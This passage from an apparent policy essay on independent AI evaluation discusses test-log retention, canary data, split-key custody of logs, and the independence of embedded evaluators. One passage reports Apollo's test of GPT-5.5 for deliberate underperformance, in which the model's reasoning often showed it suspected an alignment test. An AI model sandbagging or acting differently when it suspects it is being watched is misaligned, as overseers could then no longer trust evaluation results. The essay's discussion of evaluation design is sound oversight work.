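Brundage and colleagues propose going further than the Code, though their proposal does not bind any company. They ask companies not to view, retain or train on auditors' test material without consent, whether or not the model is on the market. They also want auditors to cover more risks, including addiction to chatbots and the theft of user data.

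The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI, issued AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce is the nonprofit that founded and chairs the network. AEF-1 includes checks for conflicts of interest, such as an evaluator's employment and ownership ties. Conflicts of interest matter for test logs because, under the Code, the evaluator decides whether the developer may keep the logs. An evaluator that hoped for a job or more work from the developer might agree too readily.

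OpenAI published parts of its contracts with outside testers in the appendix to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The excerpts restrict how testers can use OpenAI's information but don't address how OpenAI can use the testers' prompts. Testers must get written approval before they publish. Under one clause, OpenAI licenses a tester's work back to the tester "as applicable", which implies that OpenAI owns the work under some contracts. If that work included newly written test questions, the tester would have difficulty keeping them from OpenAI.

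In practice OpenAI has offered more protection than these clauses suggest. It says it gave outside testers of GPT-5 zero data retention "where needed", which partly answers Bucknall and colleagues' question about whether evaluators get it. It doesn't say who decides when it is needed. Some testers also received the model's full chain of thought. An evaluator that saves the chain of thought can help explain an accident even if the developer has deleted its own copy, which reduces the downside of zero retention.

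### Who could catch a broken promise

An evaluator can't see into a developer's servers, so it usually can't tell whether the developer has kept the test prompts. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. A company's own staff are more likely to notice a breach, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

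Training on a test is easier to detect than reading it, because training can leave traces in the next model. Brundage and colleagues suggest using canary data, marked items whose later appearance reveals that a developer trained on the test. For example, an evaluator could write 20 prompts about factory safety, each mentioning an invented pump supplier and a random four-digit part number. When the developer releases its next model, the evaluator asks it for the part numbers. A model that never saw the prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing any given number and about a 1 in 500,000 chance of getting two or more right, so two correct answers would be strong evidence of training.

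If the model gets none right, that proves much less. The experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a few copies of a test in the training data barely improve a model's score, so a developer could train on each prompt once without the model being able to recite the part numbers. The evaluator would be more likely to detect this if it could see the probability the model assigns to each number. It could then compare the number it used with 99 that it didn't use. A model that wasn't trained on the prompts would rank the real number first only 1% of the time. The Code asks signatories to give evaluation teams this kind of raw output where appropriate.

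Canary data also fails if the developer's staff rewrite the questions before training on them, because rewriting removes the invented suppliers but keeps the subject of the test. It can't reveal that a developer has read the prompts and built a filter, because a filter doesn't change the model's weights.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it protects | Who could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
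| EU Code, before release | Voluntary, in use | Test data from storage and analysis | Company staff, or the AI Office if it demands records |
| EU Code, after release | Voluntary, in use | Test data from training, and results from use for other purposes | The same, and the evaluator through canary data if the developer trains on it |
| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Test material from viewing, retention and training | An auditor with deep access, or the evaluator through canary data |
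| AEF-1 | Published standard | The evaluator's independence | Anyone who knows about its staff's jobs and its funding |
| OpenAI's zero retention | In use "where needed" | Prompts and answers from storage | Company staff |

### Keeping a log without exploiting it

A company could let its security staff, but not the people who train its models, read evaluators' prompts. It would store the prompts in a database that the training systems can't open, and record who ran each search and why. The Code's rule for released models supports this separation to some extent, because it limits what a company can use results for, but it lets each company decide which staff may look. The separation is cheap and would prevent most accidental leaks into training data. It offers little protection against executives, who can give orders to both teams.

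A stronger arrangement, so far only proposed, would put the logs beyond the developer's control. The developer's server would encrypt each prompt and answer as soon as the model had finished with them, and a third party would hold the key. If an alarm went off, the third party would decrypt the relevant records.

Splitting the key so that no single party can use it would be safer still. Suppose the key is 7. Someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives one point on it to each of three parties: (1, 10) to the third party, (2, 13) to the evaluator and (3, 16) to the developer's security team. Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same idea with much larger numbers and different arithmetic. With the key split this way,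 the developer and the third party could open the logs even if the evaluator had caused the accident and refused to help.

The rules for opening the logs need as much care as the encryption. If a monitor wrongly flags one prompt in 1,000, an evaluator that sends 500 prompts has a 39% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. A test full of dangerous questions would set off many more. The third party should therefore unlock only the flagged conversation at first, and tell the evaluator so that it can retire the questions in that conversation. To protect covert tests, the developer would have to encrypt every customer's logs this way, since it wouldn't know which customer was the evaluator.

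Even then, the developer's server would handle the prompts in plain text before encrypting them, so a dishonest developer could keep a second copy. Preventing that would require a secure enclave like the one in the Google DeepMind pilot. Third-party custody suits a developer that intends to keep its promise and wants to stop curious staff from reading the prompts, or to avoid suspicion.

Evaluators can also wait to tell the developer what they asked the model. Undercover testers already do this, as when Reuters contacted xAI only after finishing its first round of tests on Grok. In a declared test with zero retention, an evaluator could report the kinds of failure it found at once and hand over the exact prompts after retesting the repaired model. It could give the developer a hash of the prompts on the first day, to prove later that it hadn't changed them. Evaluators would still need to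 disclose dangerous faults sooner.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried the opposite approach of bringing evaluators inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

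OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are better than those in the 2025 contract excerpts, which required testers to get OpenAI's approval to publish at all.

The comparison with bank examiners makes AI companies look more strictly supervised than they are, because a bank can't make its examiners leave, while METR is at Anthropic at the company's invitation.

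An embedded evaluator gives up most of the secrecy that an outside one can have, because its staff work on the company's premises and systems. But it can check for things that no secret test would show, such as whether engineers weakened a model before another evaluator's test or whether the training data contains that evaluator's prompts. An outside evaluator could therefore run secret tests while an embedded one checks that the company hasn't interfered with them. The embedded evaluator would need permission to examine the company's records and training data, and a company that could narrow the agreed scope of its work could also deny that access.

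### What evaluators gain from working with developers

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 is one of the best arguments for close access. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead someone to remove its abilities or block its release, then checked whether it underperformed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the model answered nearly everything correctly. But in 52% of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo would have had no reason to doubt the result if it had seen only the answers.

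Developers also know how to get the best performance from their models. UK AISI's results on one hacking test improved by up to 59% when it let the model use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and were still improving at that limit. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking tasks if the surrounding software condenses earlier work while keeping the important parts. An evaluator that didn't know this could conclude that a dangerous model was fairly safe. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023, when it said it could have helped an auditor if it had known more about the auditor's approach.

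Developers can give evaluators most of this help without seeing any questions. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to draw out its models' full abilities, and also recommends private or newly written tasks. Sometimes a developer does need to see a test, for example to find out why a tool keeps crashing. If the tool crashed on six of 300 tasks, the evaluator could let the developer see those six, replace them afterwards and keep the other 294 private. The Code's requirement of express permission suits this kind of limited sharing.

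Anthropic's remark is therefore a good reason to talk to evaluators before a test, but a weak reason to log everything they ask. It is strongest for a new kind of test, when neither side knows what a fault in the test looks like and the developer's engineers may be the only people who can tell it from a fault in the model.

### Whether embedded evaluators are independent

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists conditions for making these arrangements credible. Its conditions are that AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Each company should also embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. OpenAI, which has four embedded organisations, seems closer to this than Anthropic, though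 Anthropic has other evaluators with less access.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the evaluators are too close to the industry and to the charities that fund AI safety work. For example, the head of one member organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. These ties show that the field is small, which makes it harder for several embedded organisations to provide separate opinions, but they aren't evidence that anyone has softened a report. METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in disagreed with OpenAI's about the agents' goals, which is some evidence against the charge.

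In a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) lists gaps in AEF-1. According to the article, AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Better disclosure rules could close these gaps. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction.

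Bak-Coleman's more serious objection is that an evaluator may go easy on a company to be invited back. Disclosure forms can't fix this, because everyone already knows about the incentive. METR has admitted to feeling a mild form of it. One remedy is for someone other than the company to choose and pay the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to handle accreditation and funding, arguing that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators they select. That is overstated, since Grok and ChatGPT have been tested undercover, but it is close to true for unreleased models.

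### An undisclosed American framework

The US government also has an undisclosed 2026 framework for reviewing AI models, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests are any good or whether it limits what developers do with the government's prompts.

Keeping a framework from the public doesn't necessarily keep it from developers. A company that takes part in a review may learn the subjects, the scoring and even the questions, while independent researchers learn nothing. That would protect sensitive material, such as details of weapons, from hostile readers, but it wouldn't stop the company from training for the test. It would also make such training harder to detect, because independent researchers are the people most likely to notice it.

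If the government also hides its criteria from developers, the tests become harder to game, but the banks' complaint about due process then applies. The government could avoid much of that complaint by publishing the subjects it tests, the consequences of failing and its rules on test logs, and keeping only the questions and answers secret.
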